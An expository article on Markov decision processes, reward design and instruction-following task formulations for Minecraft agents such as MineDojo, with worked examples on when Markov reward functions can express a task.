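# Open-ended tasks without reward functions: instruction-following in Markov decision processes and the MineDojo benchmark

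## Markov decision processes and what reward does in them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for problems that take a series of decisions. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, which changes in response, and then the agent acts again. It also receives a numerical signal, the reward, and learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as possible. The reward normally also defines the task, so an agent that earns points for winning at chess has the task of winning at chess. Nobody has a good formula for the points for a request such as "build a house", so some researchers have tried to state tasks without one. The Markov decision process, the standard model of the field, shows most clearly what they give up by doing this.

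### States, actions and policies

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a world in which an agent makes a sequence of choices. For example, the world might be a field with one tree and one sheep, and the agent might carry an axe and shears. The *states* are the situations this world can be in: *field* (the agent has collected nothing yet), *wood* (it has wood) and *wool* (it has wool). The *actions* are the things the agent can do, here *chop* and *shear*. S is the set of all states, and A is the set of all actions.

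The *transition function* P(s′|s,a) gives the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. Chopping always works, so P(wood|field, chop) = 1. The sheep gets away half the time, so P(wool|field, shear) = 0.5 and P(field|field, shear) = 0.5. The attempt ends once the agent holds wood or wool. The *initial state distribution* ρ gives the probability of starting in each state. Every attempt here begins empty-handed in the field, so ρ(field) = 1. In a game that generates a new map each time, ρ covers an enormous number of possible starts.

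"Markov" refers to the assumption, built into P, that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that this loses no generality, since one can always enlarge the state to include whatever matters about the past. For example, if a sheep that has escaped twice becomes harder to catch, the number of escapes goes into the state.

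A *policy* π(a|s) is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always chop" is a policy, and so is flipping a coin between chopping and shearing. An agent that follows a policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions in one attempt, τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T). Its probability is a product:

p(τ) = ρ(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) P(s₁|s₀,a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) P(s₂|s₁,a₁) × …

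Suppose the coin-flipping agent tries to shear, fails, tries again and gets the wool. That trajectory has probability 1 × (0.5 × 0.5) × (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.0625. Murphy's version of the formula has another factor at each step for the reward received, but leaving it out doesn't change the state transition probabilities.

### Return and the optimal policy

A *reward function* R attaches a number to each step, depending on the state, the action and sometimes the state that follows. Writing rₜ for the reward at step t, the *discounted return* of an attempt is

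G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps the sum finite when an attempt could go on for ever (provided γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded), and it favours getting things done sooner. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. At γ = 0 the agent cares about nothing beyond its next reward.

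Chance plays a part in most worlds, so the same policy can earn different returns on different attempts. The *value* of a policy, V_π(s), is the return it earns on average starting from state s. An *optimal policy* is one with the highest value, averaged over the possible starting states:

π* = argmax over π of E[V_π(s₀)], with s₀ drawn from ρ

In the field example, suppose one reward function gives a reward of 1 when the agent gets wood and 0 otherwise, and another does the same for wool. An agent that always chops gets wood after one action, so its return is 1 under the first function and 0 under the second. An agent that always shears never gets wood, so its return under the first function is 0. Under the second, each attempt succeeds half the time, and a failure leaves the agent where it started, one step later. With γ = 0.9, its value V under the wool reward therefore satisfies V = 0.5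 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × V, which gives V ≈ 0.91.

| Reward function | Value of "always chop" | Value of "always shear" | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for wood | 1 | 0 | always chop |
| 1 for wool | 0 | 0.91 | always shear |
| 1 for either | 1 | 0.91 | always chop |

The tree, the sheep and the transition probabilities are the same in every row. Only the reward differs, and as a result so does the best policy. In the last row, chopping is better only because it is quicker; at γ = 1, both policies would have a value of 1 and both would be optimal. An MDP can therefore have several optimal policies, but they all have the same value, and any other policy can be measured against it.

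One can work out the best policy by hand in a world with three states. But nobody can write down the transition probabilities P for most worlds of interest, so the agent has to find a good policy by acting and observing the rewards.

### Minecraft, and what a player sees of it

The video game Minecraft has become a common testing ground for agents of this sort. Its world consists of blocks, which a player can dig up, carry, turn into tools and stack into buildings. An algorithm generates a new landscape for each game, which is called procedural generation. In *MINEDOJO*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) built a simulator and a large collection of tasks on top of Minecraft, partly because the game, unlike most, has no set reward to maximise and no storyline to follow. It does have a final boss, the Ender dragon, but many players skip it. A program that plays such a game is an *embodied agent*,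 meaning that it has a body in the world, perceives the world from there, and can only affect what that body can reach. The body may be simulated, as in Minecraft, or robotic.

Unlike the agent in the field with one sheep, an embodied agent in Minecraft sees only the small part of the world shown on its screen. A view of a bare stone wall could come from thousands of different places, and there may or may not be a sheep behind the wall. The standard model for this is the *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), which adds to the MDP a set of possible observations and a probability p(o|s) of each observation o in each state s. The full state still changes according to P, but the agent receives only o.

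An agent generally does better if its policy uses the whole history of observations and actions rather than only the current observation, because two situations that call for different actions may look the same. Ideally, the agent would turn that history into a belief state, which assigns a probability to every state the world might be in, and update it with each new observation. Murphy describes the exact calculation as "wildly intractable", and practical agents instead use the last few frames or a neural network with some form of memory.

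MineDojo's agents receive the screen image and facts about their own situation, such as inventory, health, location and the 3 × 3 × 3 cube of blocks around them. The simulator can also supply a lidar reading, which gives the true type of every block in the agent's line of sight. Fan and colleagues treat lidar as privileged information and leave it out of the benchmark's specification, but they use it to calculate rewards, so a reward function can depend on facts that the agent has no access to.

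### The two jobs of reward

In the sheep example, the reward for wool determines which behaviour is best. For an agent that has to learn, it is also the only feedback on how well it is doing. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, pointed out that standard practice uses a single function both to evaluate the agent and to guide its behaviour. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, credit Sorg with the distinction and describe guiding behaviour as laying the "bread crumbs" that let an agent learn a task efficiently.

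Sorg gives the example of a chess program. A reward for winning and a penalty for losing express exactly what the designer wants, but the program gets no feedback until the game ends. A reward like this, which is zero at almost every step, is called *sparse*. The designer could make the feedback *denser* by adding a reward for capturing the opponent's queen, but capturing queens is not the goal.

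One of MineDojo's tasks shows how much this can matter. The instruction is "milk a cow", and the agent starts with an empty bucket and with a cow, a sheep and a pig nearby. The sparse reward pays out when the agent has collected milk and at no other time. The dense reward, which Fan and colleagues wrote by hand, is

rₜ = 10 × max(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ, 0) + 200 × (1 if the agent has collected milk, otherwise 0)

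where dₜ is the shortest distance to the cow that the agent has achieved so far in the attempt. Each new record for closeness earns a little, and the milk earns a lot. The distance comes from the privileged lidar.

Fan and colleagues trained agents with the same network design and learning algorithm on each reward, and used the same definition of success for both. With the dense reward, agents milked the cow in 62.8% of test attempts and sheared the sheep in 52.3%. With the sparse reward, both figures were 0.0%. These are averages over three training runs that varied widely (the spread for the cow was 40.1 percentage points), so the exact percentages are imprecise, but the failure under the sparse reward is clear. The sparse reward defined the task correctly but gave agents almost nothing to learn from, because an agent acting at random will hardly ever use a bucket on a cow. Agents did better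 with the sparse reward when they had to fight a spider, winning 47.8% of the time against 87.5% with the dense reward, perhaps because a hostile spider comes to the agent.

Adding bread crumbs, or intermediate rewards, may teach the agent to collect them instead of completing the task. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent with a bonus for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly and ignore the match. A known safeguard is to give the extra reward for moving from s to s′ the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where the function Φ scores states. The extra terms then cancel along the trajectory and the total changes only by a constant, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The cow reward has a similar safeguard. It rewards the agent only for getting closer to the cow than it has been before, so walking back and forth earns nothing, and the total reward for approaching the cow, before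 discounting, cannot exceed ten times the agent's initial distance from it.

Sorg went further and argued that a designer may get better results by giving the agent a reward function different from the designer's own. Sorg tested this in a simulated 6 × 6 grid with an endless supply of worms in one corner and of fish in another. The designer's reward is 0.04 for each worm the agent eats and 1 for each fish, and the agent can eat a fish only if it has carried a worm over as bait. Sorg searched for the reward function that led a learning agent to the highest total of the designer's reward. At every time limit tested, from 1,000 to 50,000 steps, the agent with this reward function outscored one that learned from the designer's own, even after Sorg adjusted the designer's reward by the most helpful constant. With limits of up to 25,000 steps, the best reward function produced an agent that ate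 almost nothing but worms, and from 26,000 steps on it produced one that fished. Fishing yields far more reward but takes so long to learn that an agent with a short time limit does better eating worms.

The designer's preferences stayed the same, but the most useful reward to learn from changed with the deadline. Many designers still want one function both to express their preferences and to help the agent learn. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asks that a reward fit the task's objectives and speed up learning, and calls designing such rewards "inherently challenging".

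### Taking the reward away

Sorg observes that an environment rarely contains anything that emits a reward signal, so in practice the designer builds it, although textbook diagrams usually show the reward coming from the environment. For example, an agent gets a reward of 1 for collecting wool only if someone decides to assign wool that value.

It is easy enough, formally, to separate this decision from the rest. Abel and colleagues write an MDP as a pair, an environment E and a reward function R, and use the term *controlled Markov process* for the environment alone. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Creative Agents*, a paper on agents that construct buildings in Minecraft, call the same object an MDP without reward and write it

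M = (S, A, P, ρ)

with the states, the actions, the transition function and the initial state distribution as before. There is no entry for observations, so the notation treats the agent as if it could see the full state. For Minecraft that is a simplification.

Removing the reward function R leaves the policies, the trajectories and their probabilities unchanged. In the field, an agent that always chops will still have wood after one action, and an agent that always shears will still have wool after two attempts on average. But without R there is no return, so policies have no value and "optimal policy" is undefined. Chopping and shearing can't be ranked, even as equal. This differs from a reward of zero at every step, under which both policies would have the value 0 and both would be optimal.

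The usual learning methods stop working too, because they adjust the agent's estimates or policy in response to rewards. An agent can generate its own reward, for instance for reaching places it has rarely visited. Murphy covers a family of such methods under the name *intrinsic reward*. These methods give the agent something to learn from but don't specify a task. An agent rewarded only for exploring the field will find both the tree and the sheep, but will have no grounds for preferring one to the other. Zhang and colleagues leave M unchanged and specify the task separately, with an instruction in ordinary language.

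## Tasks defined by an instruction instead of a reward

### The formulation

Zhang and colleagues treat open-ended tasks as instruction-following problems, which they write as

T = (L, M)

M is the MDP without reward, (S, A, P, ρ), and L is a set of instructions. Each instruction l in L is a free-form sentence, such as "build a sandstone palace". It doesn't have to fit a template or come from a list of permitted commands. The aim is to obtain a policy

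P(a|s,l)

that gives the probability of each action a when the agent is in state s and has the instruction l, and whose behaviour is consistent with l. (This P is a policy and has nothing to do with the transition function P(s′|s,a), which Zhang and colleagues print in a different typeface.)

Because L is a set, T is a family of tasks, and a single task is a pair (l, M). In the field with one tree and one sheep, L might contain "get some wood" and "get some wool". One policy can perform both tasks by always chopping when the sentence is "get some wood" and always shearing when it is "get some wool".

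All the tasks in the family share one M, and therefore one distribution ρ over starting states. In MineDojo, however, an agent that has to put carpets on a floor starts with carpets, and one that has to dig a hole starts with an iron shovel. Strictly speaking, each of these instructions needs its own ρ.

Zhang and colleagues describe open-ended tasks as having "neither fixed targets nor optimal solutions". Tasks in this notation have no optimal solution because M contains no reward to optimise. Whether they have a fixed target depends on the instruction. Many different buildings would satisfy "build a house", whereas "get some wool" has a definite target. Both can be written as (l, M), so the notation covers any task that someone can put into words, including many that are not open-ended.

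Zhang and colleagues say that they follow MineDojo in this. The idea of specifying a task by a sentence is in MineDojo, but the notation T = (L, M) seems to be Zhang and colleagues' own. Fan and colleagues build each MineDojo task around an English description of the goal, which their policy takes as an input. They write a task as a tuple that also lists the starting conditions and, for about half of the tasks, a success check, and they never state an MDP.

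### What "consistent with the instruction" leaves open

No formula defines "consistent with the instruction". In the notation, the sentences in L are only labels, and nothing connects them to the states and actions of M.

In the field, a perverse policy shears when the instruction is "get some wood" and chops when the instruction is "get some wool". Swapping the two sentences would make this policy the sensible one, but L and M would stay the same, since L would still contain the same two sentences. A rule based only on L and M therefore cannot rank the sensible policy above the perverse one. That requires knowing what the sentences mean, which L and M do not specify.

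The pair (l, M) therefore does not rank policies and gives an agent nothing to learn from. For example, a policy that always chops, whatever the instruction, is still a valid P(a|s,l).

The word "consistent" is also vague. Consistency might be all-or-nothing or a matter of degree, and it might concern only the result or also how the agent reached it. Zhang and colleagues scored finished buildings on correctness, complexity, quality of appearance and functionality (for example, whether the building has windows and entrances). Only correctness concerns whether the building matches the instruction, while the other three criteria express preferences that may not be in the instruction. A small plain hut is consistent with "build a house", but it would score badly on complexity.

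### Three things that can fill the gap

Training or scoring an agent on an instruction requires a way to connect the instruction to behaviour, which can be a reward, a set of demonstrations or a judgement of whether the agent did what was asked.

**A reward, r(recent observations, l),** is a number at every step that depends on the instruction l and on what has just happened. It gives each instruction its own returns, values and optimal policies, so ordinary reinforcement learning methods work again. *FOUNDER* (2025), a paper on agents that get MineDojo tasks as text with no success signal, includes a comparison method that uses such a reward. For each text task, this method assigns rewards to a fixed set of recorded play using MineCLIP, a model that scores how well a video clip matches a sentence. The same stretch of play can therefore receive very different rewards under different instructions.

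The optimal policy is then optimal for r, which may not agree with the instruction. Fan and colleagues write that an ideal reward of this type would be high when the behaviour in the video "faithfully follows the language description". This restates the undefined relation between behaviour and instruction, which a learned reward approximates.

**Demonstrations labelled with l.** These are recorded trajectories, each with the instruction that it carries out. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the recorded actions, by maximising the sum of

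log P(aₜ|sₜ,l)

over all the recorded steps. No reward is necessary, and policies can now be ranked by how well they predict what the demonstrators did. Suppose there are ten recorded actions labelled "get some wool", all of them *shear*. A policy that shears with probability 0.9 gives these recordings a probability of 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, while a coin-flipping policy gives them 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001, so the first policy is much better by this measure. But the measure is resemblance to the demonstrators. A policy that found a faster way to get wool, which nobody had recorded, would score badly.

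Demonstrations also have to include the players' actions, which most gameplay videos don't record. In *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023) contrast MineRL, a dataset of human play that includes these actions, with the much larger supply of YouTube videos, which show only the screen. They prefer to learn a reward from the videos because they are easier to collect.

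**A verdict, f(trajectory, l),** is a success-or-failure judgment or a score that a person, program or model gives to a finished attempt. Averaging the verdicts over many attempts gives a success rate, which can be used to rank policies.

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?*, define Minecraft tasks in this way. Their agents build circuits out of redstone, the game's equivalent of electrical wiring, that have to light a number of lamps in a given pattern. Each task is a tuple

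m = (I, s₀, u, φ)

where I is the written instruction, s₀ the starting state of the world, u a stimulus such as pressing a button, and φ a checking program. When the agent has finished building, an evaluator applies the stimulus, records the state of the world at every tick (the game's unit of time) and runs φ on the record. Different circuits can light the lamps in the right pattern, and any of them will pass. So a task can leave the solution open and still have an exact verdict. "Build a house" is harder because nobody has a program that recognises a house, let alone a good one.

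One of these additions can often be turned into another. *GROW* (2026), which trains agents on Minecraft tasks such as "kill zombie" and "mine gold ore", turns a verdict into a reward by giving 1 when successful completion can be verified and 0 otherwise. This makes the optimal policy well defined again but also brings back the problem of sparse rewards. Fan and colleagues turn verdicts into demonstrations by having agents store their successful attempts and learn to imitate them. They also turn a reward into a verdict by counting an attempt as a success if its average MineCLIP score is above a threshold.

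### Why a single state is often not enough

Rewards in an MDP usually depend on the current state and action, but many instructions can't be checked from these alone. For example, if a judge sees only the latest image from the agent's screen, and it shows a sheep without wool, the judge can't tell whether the agent followed the instruction "shear the sheep" or found the sheep already bare. Wool in the agent's inventory doesn't prove that it sheared the sheep either, because a Minecraft player can also get wool by killing one.

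This example has two difficulties. The image may lack facts that are in the simulator's state. Even the full state may not record how the wool got into the inventory, which matters because the instruction asks for a particular way of getting it. One could add the relevant history to the state, as the Markov assumption allows, but someone would then have to decide which parts of the past are relevant to each possible instruction.

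Jiang and colleagues use a partially observable version of the model that deals with some of this. At each step t the agent receives an observation oₜ and a language prompt G (their letter for the instruction), takes an action, and gets the reward

rₜ = Φ(Vₜ, G)

Vₜ is a short video clip, a fixed-length sequence of observations ending at step t. The function Φ maps the clip and the instruction to a number, and the agent tries to maximise its expected return. A clip that shows the agent walk up to a woolly sheep, use the shears and leave it bare is far better evidence of shearing than the last frame alone.

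Jiang and colleagues write the policy as π(aₜ|oₜ), without G, although they say the agent receives the prompt. This works for a single task, but a policy that follows many instructions would also have to depend on G, as P(a|s,l) depends on l.

The fixed length of the clip is a more serious limitation, because anything that happened before the clip began has no effect on the reward. MineCLIP's clips have 16 frames, which may be enough to show a sheep being sheared, but building a house takes far longer, and the last 16 frames may show only a wall. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by evaluating φ on the whole record from the moment of the stimulus. Some of their tasks require this because lamps must come on one after another with specified delays, and the order can't be determined from a single tick.

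### Goals and contexts that come with a reward

The idea of training one policy for many tasks predates T = (L, M). Two established extensions of the MDP already allow it, and both still use a reward.

In a *goal-conditioned MDP*, the policy π(a|s,g) depends on a goal g. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) assumes that every goal comes with a predicate

f_g: S → {0, 1}

that is, a function that returns 1 for the states in which the agent has achieved the goal and 0 for all others. If the state is a position (x, y) and the goal is to reach a certain x-coordinate, then f_g returns 1 whenever x = g. The reward follows directly. It is −1 at every step at which the goal is not achieved and 0 otherwise.

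The predicate also lets an agent learn from failure. If the agent tries to reach x = 5 but ends up at x = 3, it can learn from the attempt as a success at reaching x = 3. This is the "hindsight" of the title. It works because anyone can tell from a position which goal it satisfies.

This is harder when the goals are sentences. *ETHER* (2023), which deals with goals such as "pick up the blue ball", observes that an earlier adaptation of the hindsight method to language still depended on an externally supplied predicate. A state in which the agent has picked up the blue ball also satisfies "pick up a ball" and "pick up a blue object", so deciding which goals a state satisfies requires knowing how the sentences relate. *ETHER* proposes learning part of the predicate with a function that describes states in words.

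*Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022), which studies agents that set their own goals, defines a goal as a pair (z, R), where z represents the goal for the policy to pursue and R is the reward function for that goal. This differs from T = (L, M), where the instruction supplies z but not R.

Treating the instruction as part of the state produces a larger MDP that still needs a reward. This technique is standard for goals. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025), a paper on robot control, combines the state s and goal g into a single state (s, g), where g stays fixed during an attempt, and the result is an ordinary MDP. *GROW* does the same with an instruction l, using (s, l) as the state.

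Goals defined by states have the sheep problem too. *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a standard framework in which a goal is a set of states and the agent succeeds by reaching any of them. It argues that this framework is hard to scale because tasks in which the order of events matters need an extended state that tracks progress.

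The other extension is the *contextual MDP*. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, were thinking of websites whose visitors behave differently depending on age, gender or location, which the site may have to guess. They call such a fixed background fact a context, c, and map each context to a complete MDP with its own transition probabilities, reward function and initial state distribution. All of these MDPs share the same states and actions.

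An instruction can be seen as a context that the agent can observe. T = (L, M) then looks like a contextual MDP without rewards, in which the transitions and starting states are the same for every context and only the requested task changes. Hallak and colleagues make nearly the opposite simplification in their analysis, keeping the rewards the same for every context and letting the transitions differ. This makes sense for a website whose owner wants the same thing from every visitor.

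Hallak and colleagues also note that if there are K contexts and the agent can observe which one it is in, it can learn K separate models. This would work for two sentences about wood and wool. But free-form language allows a practically unlimited number of sentences, so an instruction-following agent must handle some it has never seen, whichever of the three additions it learns from.

| Model | What picks out one task | Reward |
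|---|---|---|
| MDP | nothing (there is only one task) | R(s, a) |
| Goal-conditioned MDP | a goal g | R(s, a, g), often derived from a predicate f_g |
| Contextual MDP | a context c | a reward function for each c |
| Instruction-following problem (L, M) | an instruction l | none until somebody adds one |

### The other meaning of "open-ended"

So far "open-ended" has described a task with no fixed target and no optimal solution. Much of the literature instead uses the word for a process that never stops producing new things. This usage comes partly from artificial life, a field that simulates evolution, where researchers asked why natural evolution keeps producing new forms while most simulations stop changing or repeat themselves.

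Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) turned this into a definition in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*. A process produces a stream of *tokens*, which can be anything, such as organisms, goals or policies. An observer considers the process open-ended if, for any time t, there is a later time t′ at which the process produces a token that is new to that observer. The number of distinct tokens therefore has no upper limit, because there is always another new one later.

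Novelty depends on the observer in this definition, so a trivial process can qualify if the observer is undemanding. Sigaud and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to count to N, for ever larger N. Each N is a new goal, so the process qualifies, although hardly anyone would find it interesting. They suggest stricter observers as one remedy. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) instead requires the products to be both novel and learnable, meaning that an observer who has seen more of them can predict later ones better. Changing television channels at random may provide endless novelty, but it doesn't count because the previous channels don't help predict the next one. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts the same two conditions.

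The two meanings are independent. "Count to 1,000" has a completely fixed target, and yet it can belong to an open-ended process. "Build a house" is an open-ended task even if the agent builds one house and never does anything else. The process sense doesn't require anyone to give up rewards, either. Sigaud and colleagues define their goal-conditioned problems with a reward function that depends on the goal and the whole history of observations and actions, which would also take care of the sheep. (There is a third, looser usage. In *Optimus-2* (2025), a paper on a Minecraft agent, "open-ended instructions" are instructions with flexible wording, whatever the task.)

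Fan and colleagues use "open-ended" in both of its main senses in MineDojo without defining either. Sigaud and colleagues noticed this and concluded that the main idea in MineDojo was a "wide variety" of environments, tasks and goals.

Fan and colleagues rely on the process sense of "open-ended" to motivate MineDojo. They call for environments with an unlimited variety of goals, cite the literature on open-ended evolution, and contrast natural evolution, which has continued for billions of years, with agents that stop improving once training converges in a narrow environment. They rely on the task sense when they say that some tasks, such as building "an epic modern house with two floors and a swimming pool", are hard to evaluate automatically, and when they argue for a learned reward where no simple success criterion exists.

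MineDojo's "thousands of diverse open-ended tasks" don't fit either sense very well. The suite has 1,581 programmatic tasks, whose success a program can check, and 1,560 creative tasks, for which such a check is hard to write. Many of the creative tasks are open-ended in the task sense. Most of the programmatic ones, such as crafting a wooden sword, have a definite target, and Fan and colleagues describe them as generally less open-ended. A fixed list of about 3,000 tasks isn't open-ended in the process sense either, because it runs out. The experiments also don't test for endless novelty. Fan and colleagues trained agents on 12 chosen tasks and measured how often they succeeded, so the results are evidence about whether an agent can follow particular instructions. The hope of developing agents that never stop learning remains a reason for building the benchmark.

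## Which tasks a reward function can and cannot express

Leaving R out of the model is a choice of notation and doesn't show that open-ended tasks have no reward. The claim that they have none could mean that no reward function expresses the task, that one exists but is impractical to write by hand, or that people would disagree about which one to use.

Most of the theory is about whether a reward function exists. It starts from Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number the agent receives over time. If Sutton is right, "build a house" has a reward function, even if nobody has found it. After others had found cases where the hypothesis fails, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gave the exact conditions under which it holds.

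### Defining a task and expressing it

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who must choose a task for a learning agent, Bob, and then find a signal that will get him to do it. They ask which tasks Alice could convey using reward as the signal. The answer depends on what counts as a task, and they consider three definitions. Alice might divide all policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. She might rank policies, possibly leaving some pairs unranked. Or she might rank trajectories of a fixed length, which lets her say things like "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or at least the halfway point within twenty".

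The analysis covers only *Markov* reward functions, which depend on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, but not on anything earlier. Such a function expresses a set of acceptable policies if every policy in the set is optimal from the starting state and all other policies are worse.

A reward function can easily express a task when only one policy is acceptable. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that if this policy always takes the same action in the same state, Alice can give a reward of +1 whenever the agent takes that action and −1 whenever it takes another. In the field with one tree and one sheep, this means +1 for shearing and −1 for chopping. The same method works for a policy that builds one particular cabin. But Alice must already have the policy, and an agent that builds a better cabin loses points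 for every action that differs from the original policy's.

The trick can fail when more than one policy is acceptable. Abel and colleagues prove that under each of their three definitions of a task, there are tasks that no Markov reward function expresses. They also give an algorithm that, for any finite environment and any task under these definitions, either finds a suitable reward function or correctly reports that none exists. It runs in polynomial time, so the work grows moderately with the size of the input.

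The algorithm uses the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards. The weight on the reward for a given action in a given state is the average number of times the policy takes that action there, with later times discounted. For example, with γ = 0.9, an agent that always shears makes a discounted average of 1.82 attempts. Each attempt earns 0.5 on average, so the policy's value is 0.91, as found earlier. The requirement that every acceptable policy have a higher value than every unacceptable one is therefore a list of linear inequalities with the rewards as unknowns, which standard methods can solve.

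Abel and colleagues ran the algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 sets at a time, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no reward function. The share with one fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. This suggests that open-ended tasks, which have many dissimilar solutions, may be less likely to have a reward function, although Abel and colleagues warn that such trends may not hold in other environments.

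### An example with two states

Suppose an agent builds huts for ever. In state s₀ it builds the walls and in state s₁ it adds the roof, after which it returns to s₀ for the next hut. In each state it can use wood (a₁) or stone (a₂). Write π₁₂ for the policy that uses wood for the walls and stone for the roof, and so on. This is a concrete version of an abstract example from Abel and colleagues. The value of a policy πᵢⱼ is

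V(πᵢⱼ) = [R(s₀, aᵢ) + γR(s₁, aⱼ)] / (1 − γ²)

Alice accepts any hut that isn't all stone, so π₁₁, π₁₂ and π₂₁ must all be optimal and π₂₂ must be worse. The policies π₁₁ and π₂₁ differ only in the walls, so they can have equal values only if wood and stone walls earn the same reward. Likewise, π₁₁ and π₁₂ differ only in the roof, so both kinds of roof must earn the same reward. But then π₂₂ has the same value as the others, and the all-stone hut is optimal too.

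Skalse and Abate (2024) give the general rule in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. A set of policies can be exactly the optimal policies for some Markov reward only if it contains every policy that keeps to a list of allowed actions in each state, and no others. The reward can then be 0 for an allowed action and −1 for any other. In this example, both materials have to be on both lists, so the all-stone hut is allowed too.

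Abel and colleagues also consider a looser requirement, the *range* condition. Acceptable policies may differ in value, so long as each of them beats every unacceptable one. A reward of 1 for using wood and 0 for using stone now works. With γ = 0.9, the values are:

| Policy | Walls | Roof | Acceptable to Alice | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₁₁ | wood | wood | yes | 10 |
| π₁₂ | wood | stone | yes | 5.26 |
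| π₂₁ | stone | wood | yes | 4.74 |
| π₂₂ | stone | stone | no | 0 |

The reward function adds a preference that Alice doesn't have. Only π₁₁ is optimal under it, so an agent that learns perfectly will build only wooden huts.

The range condition doesn't rescue every task. Suppose Alice wants each hut to have one part of wood and one of stone, so that only π₁₂ and π₂₁ are acceptable. Whatever the rewards,

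V(π₁₂) + V(π₂₁) = V(π₁₁) + V(π₂₂)

because each side uses each of the four rewards once. The two mixed huts therefore can't both beat the two plain ones.

At least two methods avoid this problem. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, uses two rewards instead of one and accepts a policy if its value under each reward reaches a minimum. Here, using a₂ (stone) earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second, and the minimums are 2 and −8, so the discounted amount of stone must lie between 2 and 8. The mixed policies pass with amounts of 4.74 and 5.26, while the plain ones fail with 0 and 10.

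The other way is to include the walls' material in the state, so the reward for the roof can depend on it. In Minecraft the full state already contains this, because the walls are still standing when the agent reaches the roof. So this failure comes from leaving information out of the state, and it is weak evidence that building tasks have no reward function.

### What preferences have to be like

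Bowling and colleagues start from preferences instead of policies. The things to compare are histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and gambles between histories. A ≿ B means that A is at least as good as B, and pA + (1 − p)C is a gamble that gives A with probability p and otherwise C. Four axioms come from the expected utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

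- **Completeness:** for any A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A. If both hold, the person is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
- **Independence:** A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C, for any C and any p strictly between 0 and 1. Someone who prefers a cabin to a tower should also prefer a coin toss between a cabin and a hole in the ground to one between a tower and the same hole.
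- **Continuity:** if A ≿ B ≿ C, there is some p at which pA + (1 − p)C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function u that gives each history a number and ranks all gambles correctly by their expected utility. A reward function follows at once. After a history h, the reward for the next step t is the utility that this step adds:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

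where h·t is the history h followed by t. The door that turns a shed into a house might earn a lot, and one more block in a thick wall might earn nothing. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history (if the empty history counts as 0). But each of them may depend on everything that has happened so far, and Bowling and colleagues note that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute them.

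A Markov reward needs a fifth axiom, which they call *Temporal γ-Indifference*. Here t·A means that step t happens first and A follows, and ~ means indifference:

[1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·A) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] B ~ [1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·B) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] A

In terms of utility, this simplifies to

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

Putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the difference between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1. It can shrink the difference but never reverse it. The *Markov Reward Theorem* states that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) such that

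u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

This is the discounted return, except that the discount may vary from step to step.

Alice wants the walls and roof made of different materials, one wood and one stone. This breaks the fifth axiom if the state doesn't record what the walls are made of, because her preference between a wooden and a stone roof depends on that earlier step. "Shear the sheep" has a similar problem, since the value of having wool depends on how the agent got it.

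A common remedy is a *reward machine*, a small automaton that tracks the relevant events. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes it as adding just enough memory to make the reward Markov again. This memory is finite, though, and *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) points out that ordinary reward machines can't handle tasks that involve counting, and proposes an extension that can. "Plant a sapling for every tree you cut down" would be such a task if the number of trees were unlimited.

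For open-ended tasks, the history-dependent reward matters most. A judge who gives every finished attempt a numerical score in effect defines a utility function on histories. Ranking policies by their average score automatically satisfies the first four axioms, and the simplest reward gives the score only at the end of the attempt. So a reward function exists for any instruction, including "build a house", if a judge can score the results and the average score is what matters. This reward is sparse, and its quality depends on how well the judge scores the attempts.

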